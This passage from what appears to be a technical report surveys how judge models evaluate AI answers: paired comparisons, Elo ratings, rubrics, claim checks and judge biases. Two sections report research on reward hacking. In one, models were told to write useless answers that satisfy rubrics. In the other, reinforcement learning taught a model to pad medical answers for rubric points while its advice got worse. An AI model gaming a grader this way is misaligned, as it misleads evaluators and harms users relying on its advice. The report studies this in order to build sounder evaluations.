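In the paired method, the judge sees the prompt and two answers, and picks the better one or calls a tie. The evaluator then repeats the call with the order reversed, because many judges favour the answer in a particular position. In Anand's experiment, a system won 8.6 percentage points more often when its answers came first. If an answer wins in both orders, it gets one point. If the verdicts conflict, a common rule is to call a tie and give each answer half a point. A system's win rate is its share of the points over all prompts.

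Unlike average grades, win rates do not depend on how the grades are spaced, because they ignore the size of each change. If a large budget changes two grades of 3 into a 5 and a 2, as in the earlier example, it wins one prompt and loses the other, so its win rate is 50% whatever the spacing. The drawback is that a budget that slightly improves the answers to 60 prompts out of 100 and ruins the other 40 has a win rate of 60%.

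With more than two systems, the evaluator has to choose which pairs to compare. The cheap option is to compare every system with one fixed baseline, as Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval, a set of 805 general instructions, both do. A round robin compares every system with every other. The Bradley-Terry model, published in 1952, then turns the results into one strength s for each system, such that

P(i beats j) = e^(s_i) / (e^(s_i) + e^(s_j)).

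A fitting program finds the strengths that make the observed wins and losses most likely. Many leaderboards convert these strengths to Elo points, the unit of chess ratings, in which a win rate of p corresponds to a lead of 400 × log₁₀(p / (1 − p)). A 64% win rate is a lead of about 100 points, and 76% is about 200. An evaluator can also test the model's predictions. For example, if A beats B 64% of the time and B beats C 64% of the time, A should beat C 76% of the time.

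A lead in Elo points measures how reliably a judge prefers one system to another, which depends on the judge's noise as well as on the answers. Suppose two answers have long-run average scores that differ by 0.5, from a judge with noise of 1.0. If the evaluator scores each answer once and declares the higher one the winner, the better answer wins 64% of the time, a lead of about 100 Elo points. If the evaluator averages four scores for each answer first, the better answer wins 76% of the time, a lead of about 200, even though the answers are unchanged. Elo leads add up, and those from the same judging procedure can show that one increase in budget did more than another, but an Elo point has no fixed value in quality or in dollars.

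Yagubyan measured the noise in paired verdicts by having two small OpenAI models, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini, each compare 29 pairs of answers 50 times. On average, 13.6% of the verdicts on a pair differed from the majority. The noise was concentrated in some pairs. Each judge gave the same verdict all 50 times on about three pairs in ten, but went against its majority verdict more than a fifth of the time on eight of the 29. It took 11 votes on average to recover the majority of 50 votes with 95% probability. These figures are probably high for current use, because the judges are old and the answers were deliberately close in quality. The order of the answers also varied at random between trials, so some of the reversals reflect position rather than chance.

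### When preferences go round in a circle

The Bradley-Terry model assumes that each system has a single strength, so if A beats B and B beats C, A should beat C. Judges sometimes violate this pattern, even when they aren't careless. For example, a judge who always prefers whichever of two letters is better on at least two of three criteria can prefer the first letter to the second, the second to the third, and the third to the first.

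| Criterion | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | A | B | C |
| Clarity | B | C | A |
| Tone | C | A | B |

A beats B on accuracy and tone, B beats C on accuracy and clarity, and C beats A on clarity and tone. No letter is the best, even though the judge applied its rule correctly each time. Deciding how much each criterion counts would resolve this, but more calls to the judge would not, because the rule itself does not define a ranking.

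Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, measured how often a judge's preferences among three answers are inconsistent, such as preferring A to B, B to C, and C to A. They had GPT-4-Turbo and GPT-3.5-Turbo compare answers from sets of three models on the AlpacaEval instructions, calling the judge twice in each order. GPT-4-Turbo's preferences were inconsistent on 4.0% of instructions when the three models differed clearly in ability, and on 8.5% when they were close. GPT-3.5-Turbo's were inconsistent on 21–23% in every case. A judge that tossed a coin for each pair would produce circular preferences 25% of the time.

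Position effects explained some of the inconsistency, but it persisted on instructions where GPT-4-Turbo gave the same verdict whichever answer came first. *LFQA-HP-1M* (2026), a dataset of preferences between long answers to questions, also found circular preferences in later judges, in 4.7% of cases for GPT-4o, 12.2% for Llama-4 and 15.3% for Gemini-2.5.

Circular preferences matter most when an evaluator uses a fixed baseline. Suppose a medium budget beats a small one in 60% of comparisons, a large one beats the medium in 60%, and the small one beats the large in 60%. The evaluator would then pick a different budget depending on which one was the baseline.

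| Baseline | Small | Medium | Large | Apparent winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 50% | 60% | 40% | Medium |
| Medium | 40% | 50% | 60% | Large |
| Large | 60% | 40% | 50% | Small |

A round robin would rate all three as equal, which at least exposes the problem. Xu and colleagues found no complete circles like this one when they averaged over all instructions, but they did find inconsistent margins. GPT-4-Turbo, which was both a contestant and the judge, drew level with GPT-4o, and GPT-4o beat Claude 3 Opus 68% of the time. If the margins were consistent, GPT-4-Turbo would also have beaten Claude 3 Opus 68% of the time, but it won 72%. Its lead over Claude 3 Opus is about 131 Elo points when calculated through GPT-4o and 164 when calculated from their direct comparison.

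Even these milder inconsistencies changed the rankings. When Xu and colleagues used each of 20 models in turn as the baseline, only 20% of the models kept the same rank in all 20 lists. A round robin with Bradley-Terry scores required many more comparisons and agreed modestly better with Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote between chatbots' answers. The rank correlation (Kendall's τ, with a correction for length) rose from 0.82 to 0.86.

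A baseline can also be a poor choice because it is too strong or too weak. Don-Yehiya, Yehudai and colleagues (2026), in *Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection*, tried 22 models as the baseline on the 750 prompts of Arena-Hard v2.0. The strongest model, o3, was the worst baseline. It beat every other model on about 500 prompts, so those prompts could not distinguish between the others. The ranking it produced had a correlation of 0.82 with the ranking from the full round robin, compared with 0.96 for the best baseline, a mid-ranked model.

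An evaluator needs 617 prompts on which two models' verdicts against the baseline differ to show that one model wins 55% of them. With o3 as the baseline, collecting that many takes 1,372 prompts in total. Don-Yehiya and colleagues advise skipping the fixed baseline when there are three systems or fewer, or when a natural comparison exists. Choosing a budget often fits this advice, since the practical question is whether the next budget up beats the current one, and an evaluator can compare those two directly.

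### How the two methods compare

Paired comparison is usually more sensitive than scoring each answer separately. *PersEvalBench* (2026) tested both methods on 403 pairs of replies in which one reply made better use of what the system knew about the user. When the judge scored each reply separately from 1 to 5, the better reply scored higher in 63.0% of pairs, tied in 35.9%, and scored lower in about 1%. When the judge compared the two replies, it picked the better one in 89.0% of pairs and the worse one in 11%. Single scores fell short mainly because of ties, and breaking the ties at random would have made them right about 81% of the time. A finer scale or expected scores might close part of the remaining gap.

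Anand found a larger difference when ranking whole systems. He had four judges compare systems with a fixed baseline on shared prompts, and the limit on one judge's reliability rose to 0.986, above every limit he had measured for single scores. The final analysis included only 11 systems, some of them far apart in ability, but the limit was still 0.95 or higher without the oldest models. Even with a reliable judge, small studies were imprecise. With one judge and 500 prompts, two systems' win rates against the baseline had to differ by about 10 points before the difference could be distinguished from chance. The median improvement in the 53 published win-rate comparisons he collected was 7 points.

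Pairwise comparison is also sensitive to irrelevant differences. In *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025) gave four open-weight judges pairs of answers that followed the same formatting instructions equally well, as a program had verified. One answer in each pair was more assertive, wordier or more flattering. The judges had to assess only whether the answers followed the instructions. When they scored each answer separately, they gave both the same score in 85–93% of cases. When they compared the two answers, they declared a tie in only 2–7% of cases, although ties were allowed.

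This makes paired verdicts easier to manipulate with style. Tripathi and colleagues also took answers that a judge had ranked second on MT-Bench questions and had a model rewrite them in the same three styles without changing their content. The rewriting reversed 35% of paired verdicts but only 9% of the orders implied by single scores. Single scores still reflected real differences in quality in a further test, where one answer broke the formatting instructions. They identified the better answer even when the worse one was more assertive, while paired accuracy fell sharply.

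The judges in these experiments had 3 to 72 billion parameters and are now old, so the exact rates may not hold for current judges. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025) cites evidence that single scores are also more vulnerable to adversarial answers, which are written to fool a judge. In an ordinary comparison of budgets, style is more likely to be a problem, because longer reasoning or more revision may change an answer's length and tone as well as its content.

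Scoring answers one at a time takes fewer calls than comparing them in pairs. For five budgets and 500 prompts, one score per answer takes 2,500 calls. Comparing four of the budgets against the fifth as a fixed baseline takes 4,000 calls with both orders, and a round robin takes 10,000, enough to score every answer four times. Each comparison also requires the judge to read two answers instead of one. The difference grows quickly when a system compares many samples for one prompt, since 16 answers need 16 single scores but 240 calls to compare every pair in both orders. Xu and colleagues choose a new system's opponents adaptively, so adding it to a ranking of 20 takes about five comparisons instead of 19 or 20.

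Finally, single scores can drift because providers update their models, sometimes without a new version number (Commey, 2026, *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt*). If the new judge is half a point stricter, it will score answers of the same quality half a point lower than the old one did. Paired comparisons are largely immune to this because the judge reads both answers together and its strictness affects both, but their results can still shift if the update changes which kinds of answers the judge favors.

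Anand's results suggest that such changes matter less than differences between systems. In his paired experiment, the effect of a particular judge on a particular system's win rate had a standard deviation of about 3 points, while the systems' win rates varied by about 28. An effect of that size is small for systems as different as his, but it could change which of two similar budgets scores higher. Evaluators can reduce this risk by fixing the judge's version, which fewer than 40% of the papers in Anand's audit did, and by rescoring a stored set of old answers whenever the judge changes.

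Paired comparison in both orders is usually the better way to tell whether a larger budget improves answers, provided that the evaluator checks for changes in style. However, it cannot show whether the improvement is worth the money. Single scores are at least meant to measure the size of a gain, and if the scale is clearly described (for example, 8 means "needs ten minutes of editing"), they can be tied to something with a price.

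### What more reasoning by the judge buys

A judge can also spend more computation on each verdict. *Scaling Evaluation-Time Compute* tested this on 3,400 mathematical solutions, asking the judge to find the first wrong step in each. It measured performance with an F1 score out of 100, which balances missed errors against false alarms. A 72-billion-parameter model not specially trained to reason scored 61.2. A reasoning model less than half its size scored 75.5 when it checked the whole solution at once.

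Two methods raised this smaller judge's score, each using about eight times as many calls. A majority vote over eight checks of the whole solution raised it to 77.8, and checking each step separately raised it slightly more, to 78.6. Doing both raised it to 82.8, above the 78.3 of a 72-billion-parameter scorer trained specifically for the task.

When a judge helps to choose the answer, its tokens count toward the test-time budget, and the system has to divide that budget between writing answers and judging them. In the same study, choosing among 8 answers with a reasoning judge beat choosing among 64 with a quick scorer by 4.3 to 6.6 percentage points at a fixed compute budget. When the judge only grades the results afterwards, its tokens count toward the evaluation's compute and do not affect the best budget for each request.

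Later studies mostly find that reasoning helps, but not for every judgement. *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (2025) compared it with other ways to improve a judge. Adding seven worked examples to the prompt of a non-reasoning judge raised accuracy by 4.5 points, less than half the gain from reasoning, at 4.5 times the compute. In *OSWorld-Pro* (2026), judges assessed the individual steps of agents that operate a computer. More reasoning improved most of their assessments, and a smaller model at high effort often beat a larger one at low effort for less money. But more reasoning generally made the two larger models less accurate at judging whether a subgoal was feasible, apparently because they became too optimistic.

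Vaugrante and Hagendorff found no benefit from additional reasoning. Their judges marked 600 answers to very difficult exam questions as right or wrong, and lowering the reasoning effort from medium to low changed neither accuracy nor leniency. But the judges had the correct answers and only had to compare them with the model's. Average accuracy was already 96.5%, which left little room for improvement.

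These results make sense if reasoning helps a judge find things it can check, such as a false step in a proof. A legal memo contains many such things, and more reasoning may reveal a citation that does not support its claim, but it is less clear that it would help a judge decide which of two sound memos a client would prefer. Xu and colleagues found that step-by-step reasoning made GPT-4-Turbo less sensitive to the order of the answers but increased its circular preferences. Chen and colleagues reserve full reasoning for the most difficult judgements, and use the signal-to-noise ratio to screen each setting before asking experts whether the scores are right.

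## Scoring with rubrics and claim checks

A rubric replaces one broad judgement with a list of narrow ones. For example, a judge model checks whether a legal memo states the notice period and whether it cites the right statute, rather than rating the whole memo from 1 to 10. A formula then turns the marks into a score. This tends to make a judge's marks more consistent, but someone has to choose the items, decide how much each one counts, and pick the formula.

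### Writing and marking the items

Chen and colleagues had specialists write rubrics for long research reports on law and tax. Each specialist, typically with more than ten years of experience, wrote a question, researched it, and then refined the question and the rubric together. The rubric was meant to be one that another professional in the field could apply correctly without knowing the particular niche. In one question, a former employee sues a New York employer for defamation over a reference that called the employee bad at the job and unpleasant. One rubric item checks whether the report explains that a pure opinion cannot be defamatory, but an opinion implying undisclosed facts can be.

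For each item, the judge reads the whole report, reasons about it, and marks the item as addressed, partially addressed, not addressed or contradicted. If it chooses addressed or contradicted, it must also quote the relevant passage so a person can check the mark quickly. The defamation item makes two points, so a report that covers only one might get partial credit. *Rubricon* (Tkachenko, Goh and colleagues, 2026) recommends splitting such items. Under its guidelines, each item tests one requirement, has a clear condition for passing, and makes sense without the rest of the rubric.

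Marking rubric items separately takes one call per item. Tkachenko and colleagues' rubrics averaged about 27 items after one round of refinement. At that length, marking answers to 500 prompts at five budgets takes 67,500 calls, compared with 2,500 for one overall score per answer.

Many rubrics distinguish between content that an answer must include and content that merely improves it. Let φ be 1 for an item that the report addresses, 0.5 for one that it partially addresses, and 0 otherwise. Chen and colleagues define completeness as

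(Σ φ over required items + Σ φ over helpful items) / (number of required items + Σ φ over helpful items).

Helpful items enter the denominator only to the extent that the report covers them, so omitting one doesn't lower the score. If a rubric has eight required items and a report addresses five, partially addresses two and misses one, its completeness is 6/8 = 0.75. If the report also covers two helpful items, its score rises to 8/10 = 0.80, although the required item is still missing. The formula also gives zero for both contradicted and absent items, so a report that misstates a point of law gets the same completeness score as one that omits it.

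Weights are another way to make some items count more. Tkachenko and colleagues give critical, major and minor items 5, 3 and 1 points. Chen and colleagues weight whole dimensions of quality. They showed experts 72 reports from four models, asked which dimension mattered most to their overall impression, and used the answers to set weights of roughly 40% for completeness, 35% for factuality, 20% for relevance and 5% for coherence. However, the experts often named the dimension with the worst flaws, so the weights partly reflect what those four models did badly. A model or a budget that fixed those flaws might call for different weights.

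### Combining the marks

The usual formula is a weighted sum. If s is 1 for an item that the judge marks as met and 0 otherwise, and w is the item's weight, the score is

Σ w × s / Σ (positive weights).

Rubric items that describe errors can have negative weights. Some evaluators replace the yes-or-no mark with the probability that the judge assigns to "yes". *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* (2026) notes that this often adds little, because confident judges assign probabilities close to 0 or 1.

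Summing marks lets a strong one make up for a weak one. *VAHBench* (2026), a benchmark for AI-generated video, illustrates the alternative with two sets of marks on three dimensions.

| Marks | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean | Lowest mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6, 0.6, 0.6 | 0.600 | 0.600 | 0.600 |
| 1, 0.75, 0.05 | 0.600 | 0.335 | 0.050 |

The geometric mean is the cube root of the product of the three marks. It penalises a near-failure that could be hidden in an arithmetic mean, but unlike the lowest mark, it still rises when the other two improve. *Conditions and methods for creating composite indices of sustainable and inclusive wellbeing* (2026), a review of measures such as the UN's Human Development Index, calls this partial compensation, meaning that a strong mark can still offset a weak one, but a weaker mark takes more to offset.

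The geometric mean can be too harsh with yes-or-no marks. Marks of 1, 1 and 0 have an arithmetic mean of 0.67 but a geometric mean of 0. *VAHBench* avoids this by raising very low marks to a small minimum, but the score then depends on the minimum chosen. Replacing the 0 with 0.05 gives a score of 0.37, while 0.01 gives 0.22. In *Judging the Justification* (2026), a judge model trained on data scored with the geometric mean did better on two benchmarks than one trained on data scored with the arithmetic mean. This is modest support for penalising uneven marks.

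The formula used to combine marks can change which answer ranks highest, even when the marks and weights are fixed. In an example from *MatrixReward* (2026), a weighted average scores one answer 0.670 and another 0.623. A formula that measures how close each answer comes to an ideal set of marks reverses the order, scoring them 0.607 and 0.669.

A sum also ignores connections between items, as *Mitigating False Credit Propagation* (2026) points out. For example, a medical reply that recommends the wrong drug could still earn points for giving that drug's correct dose. An evaluator can prevent this with a gate, which awards the dose points only if the drug is right. A sum suits a list of gift ideas, where each good idea is useful by itself, while gates suit medical or legal advice that a single mistake can ruin. The choice also affects budget comparisons. If a larger budget adds useful detail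 but doesn't fix a fatal error, the score rises under a sum and stays at zero under a gate.

### HealthBench and PRBench

OpenAI's HealthBench, from 2025, contains 5,000 health conversations. A group of 262 physicians wrote its 48,562 criteria, which add points for useful content and subtract points for errors. OpenAI found that its grader, GPT-4.1, agreed with physicians marking the same criteria about as well as the physicians agreed with each other. The best model at launch, OpenAI's o3, scored 60%.

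PRBench, from the data company Scale AI, applies the same approach to finance and law. It has 1,100 tasks and 19,356 criteria, written by 182 professionals. In 2026, Chen and colleagues tested models on the harder half of its legal tasks. Anthropic's Opus 4.8 scored 31.5%, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 31.3% and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro 29.3%. All three scored above 93% on multiple-choice questions from the American bar exam. The low PRBench scores leave plenty of room to measure improvement, but 31% doesn't mean a memo is 31% as good as a lawyer's, since nobody has shown that a lawyer would score 100%.

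Tkachenko and colleagues planned to use HealthBench's physician-written answers as models of a good reply, but found that these answers scored poorly on the benchmark's own rubrics. The physicians may have written hasty answers, or the rubrics may reward more content than a busy physician would include. Tkachenko and colleagues also left out the chemistry tasks of another expert-written benchmark, ProfBench, because some criteria were vague and others were inconsistent about numerical precision.

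Rubrics can favour long answers, because a longer answer has room to meet more criteria. HealthBench Professional, a 2026 benchmark of 525 physician-written tasks, therefore adjusts for length. Dai, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive Reward Improvement via Adversarial Meta-Prompt Evolution*, give the formula as

adjusted score = rubric score − 0.0147 × (length in characters − 2,000) / 500.

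An answer of 5,000 characters loses 8.8 percentage points. This adjustment affects comparisons between budgets if answers get longer as the budget increases. It also puts a weight on the reader's time, and the best budget may depend on that weight. In Dai and colleagues' tests, the open-weight model Qwen3.6-27B had an adjusted score of 37.4% before further training.

### Checking the claims in a long report

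A rubric written in advance can list what a report should cover, but cannot anticipate every false statement that a report might contain. To find those, an evaluator has to start from the report itself. Chen and colleagues do this in several steps:

1. A language model splits the report into sentences, extracts the factual claims, resolves ambiguous references, and breaks compound claims into single ones.
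2. The system fetches the sources that the report cites in the same paragraph as each claim.
3. A judge decides whether those sources fully support the claim, partly support it, or don't support it.
4. If the sources neither support nor contradict a claim, the judge checks whether it follows from claims already verified elsewhere in the report. This avoids penalising reports that cite a source only once.

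If the system cannot retrieve a source, it leaves that source out of the check. With φ equal to 1, 0.5 or 0 for the three levels of support, the score is

factuality = Σ φ / number of claims.

Suppose a report makes 40 claims, of which the sources fully support 30, partly support 6 and don't support 4. If partly supported claims count as half, its factuality is 33/40 = 0.83. If a larger budget adds 20 easy, well-sourced claims, the score rises to 53/60 = 0.88, although the original errors remain. An evaluator comparing budgets should therefore also report the number of unsupported claims. The check also only compares claims with their sources, so a claim can pass even if its source is wrong or out of date.

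Completeness and factuality can rank models differently. On 53 legal research questions, with all models using the same tools and software, Chen and colleagues report these scores:

| Model | Factuality | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 | 0.86 | 0.89 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.82 | 0.69 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.76 | 0.85 |
| Sonnet 5 | 0.75 | 0.86 |

Gemini's reports covered less than GPT-5.4's and Sonnet's, but Gemini's sources supported more of its claims. All four models scored between 0.98 and 1.00 on relevance, so this dimension barely separates them, even though it makes up 20% of the overall score.

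Researchers also differ on how much sourcing should count. *Dr.Credit* (2026) trains research agents with a reward in which citations count for 15%. Of that share, 40% depends only on whether the references lead to real material that the agent retrieved, which leaves 9% of the total reward for support for the claims. In Chen and colleagues' overall score, factuality counts for 35%.

Chen and colleagues also tested whether scoring an answer in parts brings a judge closer to experts. Their method, DeCE, starts from an expert-written answer to each question and divides its content into required and helpful information. The judge measures precision, the share of the model's claims that the expert answer supports, and recall, the share of the required points that the model covers. The combined score is

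F2 = 5 × precision × recall / (4 × precision + recall),

which gives more weight to recall. With precision of 0.6 and recall of 0.9, the score is 0.82, while the reverse gives 0.64.

On legal questions that four experts had also graded, DeCE's scores correlated at 0.78 with the experts' judgements, compared with 0.35 for a judge giving one overall score. Several other methods that score answers in parts reached only 0.38 to 0.48, so scoring in parts is probably not enough by itself. DeCE's advantage may come largely from deriving the criteria for each question from an expert's answer. The judge model extracts these criteria, and experts who reviewed them revised about 12%.

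DeCE needs expert answers, which evaluators can collect once for a benchmark and reuse at every test-time budget. A system answering a new request has no expert answer, so it cannot use DeCE to choose among its samples.

### Items that add noise or nothing

Some rubric items are hard to mark consistently. *RAR²* (Yin, Huang and colleagues, 2026) studied this while training models on rubric scores. For each prompt, they drew 16 answers, and the judge marked each answer on each item several times, usually five. They then compared how much each item's marks differed between answers with how much they varied when the judge marked the same answer again, much as Chen and colleagues do for whole scores. On HealthBench, unstable items made up more than 40% of the training signal.

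Yin and colleagues estimated, for each rubric item, the probability that real differences between answers explained at least half the variation in its average marks, and dropped items where this probability was too low. Models trained on the remaining items did better on new conversations scored with the full rubrics. The smaller model's HealthBench score rose from 46.2% to 49.7%, and the larger one's from 69.7% to 74.3%. Making the judge always choose its most likely next word wasn't a good substitute for dropping items, because its marks became more stable but its agreement with experts fell by more than 15% on both HealthBench and PRBench.

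Other items are stable but can't help to choose among answers, because every answer gets the same mark. In *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory* (Yazdani, Souri and colleagues, 2026), this was true of between 52% and 81% of items when a group of answers was sampled from one model. Individual verdicts were also fairly stable in this study, with about 1.3% of repeated verdicts differing from the consensus. This is compatible with Yin and colleagues' result, because they counted unstable items, used a different judge, and could class an item as unstable even if most of its verdicts agreed.

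Yazdani and colleagues use item response theory, a method from educational testing, to predict which items are informative. Let z be the quality of an answer, b the difficulty of an item, and a its discrimination, meaning how sharply the item separates better answers from worse ones. The chance of passing the item is

P(pass) = Φ(a × (z − b)),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1.

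On an easy item with difficulty −2 and discrimination 1, two answers of quality 0 and 1 pass 97.7% and 99.9% of the time, so the mark is weak evidence of which is better. On an item with difficulty 0.5 and the same discrimination, they pass 31% and 69% of the time. Doubling that item's discrimination moves the pass rates further apart, to 16% and 84%.

Yazdani and colleagues trained a language model by marking only the half of the rubric items that the model predicted would be most informative. It scored within 0.1 points of a model trained in the standard way on all the items. This saves a lot of marking in training, but when comparing budgets, items that every answer passes at one budget may still be worth keeping. If all answers at a small budget tell a patient with chest pain to call an ambulance, and one at a large budget doesn't, the ambulance item records the most important difference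 between the two budgets.

The theory assumes that every item measures the same underlying quality, which is doubtful when a rubric rewards both detail and brevity. Statistical checks also cannot show whether the items are the right ones. *Rubric-Calibrated Preferences* (2026), which applies similar checks to rubrics for search results, warns that a rubric can pass every check and still miss what makes a result relevant.

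### Rubrics written by language models

Expert rubrics are expensive, so many researchers have a language model write rubrics instead. Tkachenko and colleagues tested how closely these rubrics match expert ones. Their system, Rubricon, had GPT-5.1 draft five rubrics per task and kept the one whose items best separated GPT-5.1's answers from those of a much weaker model. It then looked for missing requirements, partly by writing bad answers that might pass the rubric, and removed misleading items.

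They then used the machine-written and expert rubrics to score the same answers from eight other models, and compared the rankings within each task. The rank correlation averaged 0.43 over four benchmarks, including 0.52 on PRBench and 0.39 on HealthBench. The best competing method averaged 0.39. If the scores are roughly normally distributed, a correlation of 0.43 means that the two rubrics agree on the better answer in about 65% of pairs, compared with 50% by chance.

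Some of the disagreement probably comes from noise in the marks and from answers of similar quality, so two expert rubrics might not agree perfectly either. The rubrics could also agree better on average scores over many tasks, which matter more for setting a general budget than the ranking on one task. But a correlation of 0.43 is too low for machine-written rubrics to replace expert ones when choosing among answers to a single prompt. Tkachenko and colleagues recommend that experts always review machine-written rubrics, and say this still saves a great deal of time.

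Machine-written rubrics are also easy to game. Dai and colleagues had a model write tasks and rubrics, then told it to write answers that met as many criteria as possible while being as useless as possible. The same model wrote an honest answer without seeing the rubric. They counted a rubric as hackable unless the honest answer outscored the useless one by at least 20 percentage points, and nearly 99% were hackable. This threshold is strict, since a rubric fails even if the honest answer wins by 15 points, but the attacks did expose real flaws. In about a third of the 12,147 successful attacks, the answer contained wrong content that no criterion penalised. Another third relied on loose wording, such as a criterion met by any answer that "mentions" a topic.

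### Higher scores and worse answers

Training a model to raise its rubric score can lead it to game the rubric, even if nobody tells it to. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) tested this with reinforcement learning, which makes a model's high-scoring answers more likely. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B, a small open-weight model, on medical rubrics whose marks were combined in a weighted sum. They then measured coverage and appropriateness on HealthBench conversations. Coverage is the score on the detailed criteria for each conversation, and appropriateness is the score on separate physician-written criteria about whether the reply made the right decision for the user.

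Coverage rose from 26.6 to 32.1, while appropriateness fell from 54.1 to 26.0. The trained model's answers were about four times as long as the untrained model's. It answered "My baby has a fever" with nearly 11,000 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria for the case. One criterion was that the advice to see a doctor shouldn't be buried in text. Two judge models without a rubric also preferred the untrained model's medical answers, in 66% and 94% of comparisons.

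In a test on the untrained model's answers, adding the name of a relevant item without discussing it raised the score by 7.3 points on average, while deleting the most important piece of advice lowered it by only 0.9. Under a weighted sum, a model can raise its score more by adding easy points than by getting the difficult decision right.

To see whether the formula was responsible, the researchers kept the wording of the criteria and changed other parts of the training.

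| Training reward | Appropriateness | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 54.1 | 26.6 |
| Weighted sum | 26.0 | 32.1 |
| Weighted sum, shorter answers | 27.1 | 30.4 |
| Points only when a whole group of criteria holds | 34.9 | 33.8 |
| One score from a judge reading the whole list | 36.7 | 34.9 |

Changing how the marks were combined recovered about a third of the lost appropriateness, while shortening the answers recovered almost none. The single score is compatible with DeCE's success because this judge still had the full list of criteria and could detect when an answer met many of them but still failed the patient.

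No formula in the study restored appropriateness to its starting level, so the weighted sum explains only part of the decline. The results come from models with 4 and 8 billion parameters, and the graders were language models rather than clinicians. The effect also varied by subject, with appropriateness falling by 29 points in medicine, 11 in science and 7 in general dialogue, but rising by 16 in writing.

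The same problem can affect comparisons between budgets. A system that uses a rubric to revise or select its answers is also optimising the score, though usually less intensely than training does. An evaluator can grade the results with criteria the system never used to see whether the answers improved or only covered more rubric items.

### Who chooses the items and weights

With a rubric, whoever chooses the items and weights decides what counts as quality. If the person who writes a legal rubric values thoroughness more than accuracy, the scores will favour thorough answers over accurate ones, even if the judge marks each item reliably.

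But people can then see the choice and dispute it. Suppose two lawyers disagree about whether Sonnet 5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote the better legal reports in the table above. An overall rating would give them little to discuss, but separate scores show that Sonnet leads by 0.17 on completeness and trails by 0.07 on factuality. If these are the only two measures, Sonnet wins whenever completeness has more than 29% of the weight. A lawyer who finds omissions easy to fix but unsupported claims dangerous might reasonably set the weight below 29%, and then Gemini wins.

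It is harder to notice what a rubric leaves out than to dispute an item it lists. Evaluators can look for missing items by asking experts why they dislike an answer that scored well, or by attacking the rubric as Dai and colleagues did.

The same approach works for choosing a budget. An evaluator can store the marks for each item and recalculate the scores under each expert's weights without calling the judge again. If the same budget scores best under every expert's weights, the experts don't need to settle their disagreement. Otherwise, they have to agree on what a good answer is before anyone can say which budget is best.

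## Biases of judge models and how to test for them

A bias in a judge's scores is an error that remains after averaging, and repeating the same call doesn't reveal it. In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) tested judges on pairs of chatbot answers. The most repeatable judge, Qwen 3 8B, had a test-retest reliability of 0.992, where 1 means identical verdicts every time. But it chose the answer in one position about 69% of the time, even though every answer appeared equally often in both.

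A judge model's bias distorts a comparison between budgets only if it affects the scores of some budgets more than others. For example, a preference for headings raises the scores of a larger budget more if that budget produces more headings.

To test for a bias, an evaluator changes one feature of the comparison while keeping the quality of the answers fixed, and checks whether the judge's verdict changes. This is easy for the order of two answers, which has nothing to do with their quality, but much harder for length or authorship.

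### Order of presentation

Suppose a judge compares answers from systems A and B on 100 prompts, once in each order. A wins in both orders on 40 prompts, B wins in both on 25, and the verdict flips on the other 35. The judge's consistency is (40 + 25) / 100 = 65%. If each flip counts as a tie, A's win rate is (40 + 35/2) / 100 = 57.5%.

A flip means that the judge chose the same position both times. Suppose it chose the second position on 28 of the 35 prompts and the first on 7. The evaluator could then have reported any of these results:

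| Method | A's win rate |
|---|---|
| A always first | 47% |
| A always second | 68% |
| Both orders, flips dropped | 61.5% |
| Both orders, flips counted as ties | 57.5% |

Testing only one order could make A appear either slightly worse than B or much better. Counting a verdict that changes with the order as a tie removes the position advantage, but also pulls the win rate towards 50%, making small differences harder to detect.

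Some flips are noise, since a judge that tossed a coin would flip on half of all pairs. The direction of the flips helps to separate noise from bias, because noise should favour each position about equally often. A split of 28 to 7 is far from even.

Judging both orders doubles the number of calls. A cheaper option is to pick the order at random for each prompt, which protects the average win rate but leaves individual verdicts biased. Evaluators can also estimate the effect of order. As *DIAL* (2026) notes, the Bradley-Terry model can include a term for it. If δ is the advantage of coming first,

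P(i beats j when i comes first) = e^(s_i + δ) / (e^(s_i + δ) + e^(s_j)).

In the example, δ is −0.44, and A would win 57.9% of the time if order had no effect. An evaluator who has estimated δ from some pairs judged in both orders can use it to correct the results for pairs judged only once, provided δ is the same for both sets.

That is a strong assumption, because the effect of order varies widely between judges. Norman and colleagues tested 21 judges in March and April 2026 and measured how far the share of verdicts for one position differed from 50%. The difference ranged from 0.2 percentage points (Gemini 2.5 Pro) to 19 (Qwen 3 8B). Small, cheap judges tended to have the largest bias, but GPT-5.4 had a difference of 8 points. The researchers had turned reasoning off, so these figures may not hold for judges that reason before giving a verdict.

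The effect also depends on the task. In the same tests, Claude Haiku 4.5 was off by only 4 points. But in *BayesJudge* (2026), changing the order of two summaries affected that model's answer in 908 comparisons. The model chose the second summary both times in 794 of them and the first both times in one. On one set of long texts in *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (2026), GPT-4o-mini changed its answer on 78.7% of pairs when the order was swapped, far more often than if it had chosen at random.

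The layout of the prompt can also affect which answer a judge prefers. Zarei, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries*, had four judges compare summaries of 200 science articles from the Guardian. When the judges had to pick a winner, swapping the order of the two summaries changed their choice on 24% to 53% of pairs, depending on the judge and the layout. In seven of the eight combinations of judge and layout, they favoured the summary next to the article. With the article at the start of the prompt, DeepSeek-V3.1 chose whichever summary came first in both orders on 52% of pairs, and whichever came second on 1%. With the article at the end, it chose whichever came second on about a quarter of pairs, and whichever came first on 7%.

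One explanation is that judges choose by position when they can't distinguish the answers by quality. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), a survey, reports that the bias is strongest when answers are close in quality, as answers from neighbouring budgets often are. But it is hard to predict which pairs will flip. In Zarei and colleagues' data, the flipped pairs were barely more similar in wording or meaning than the others.

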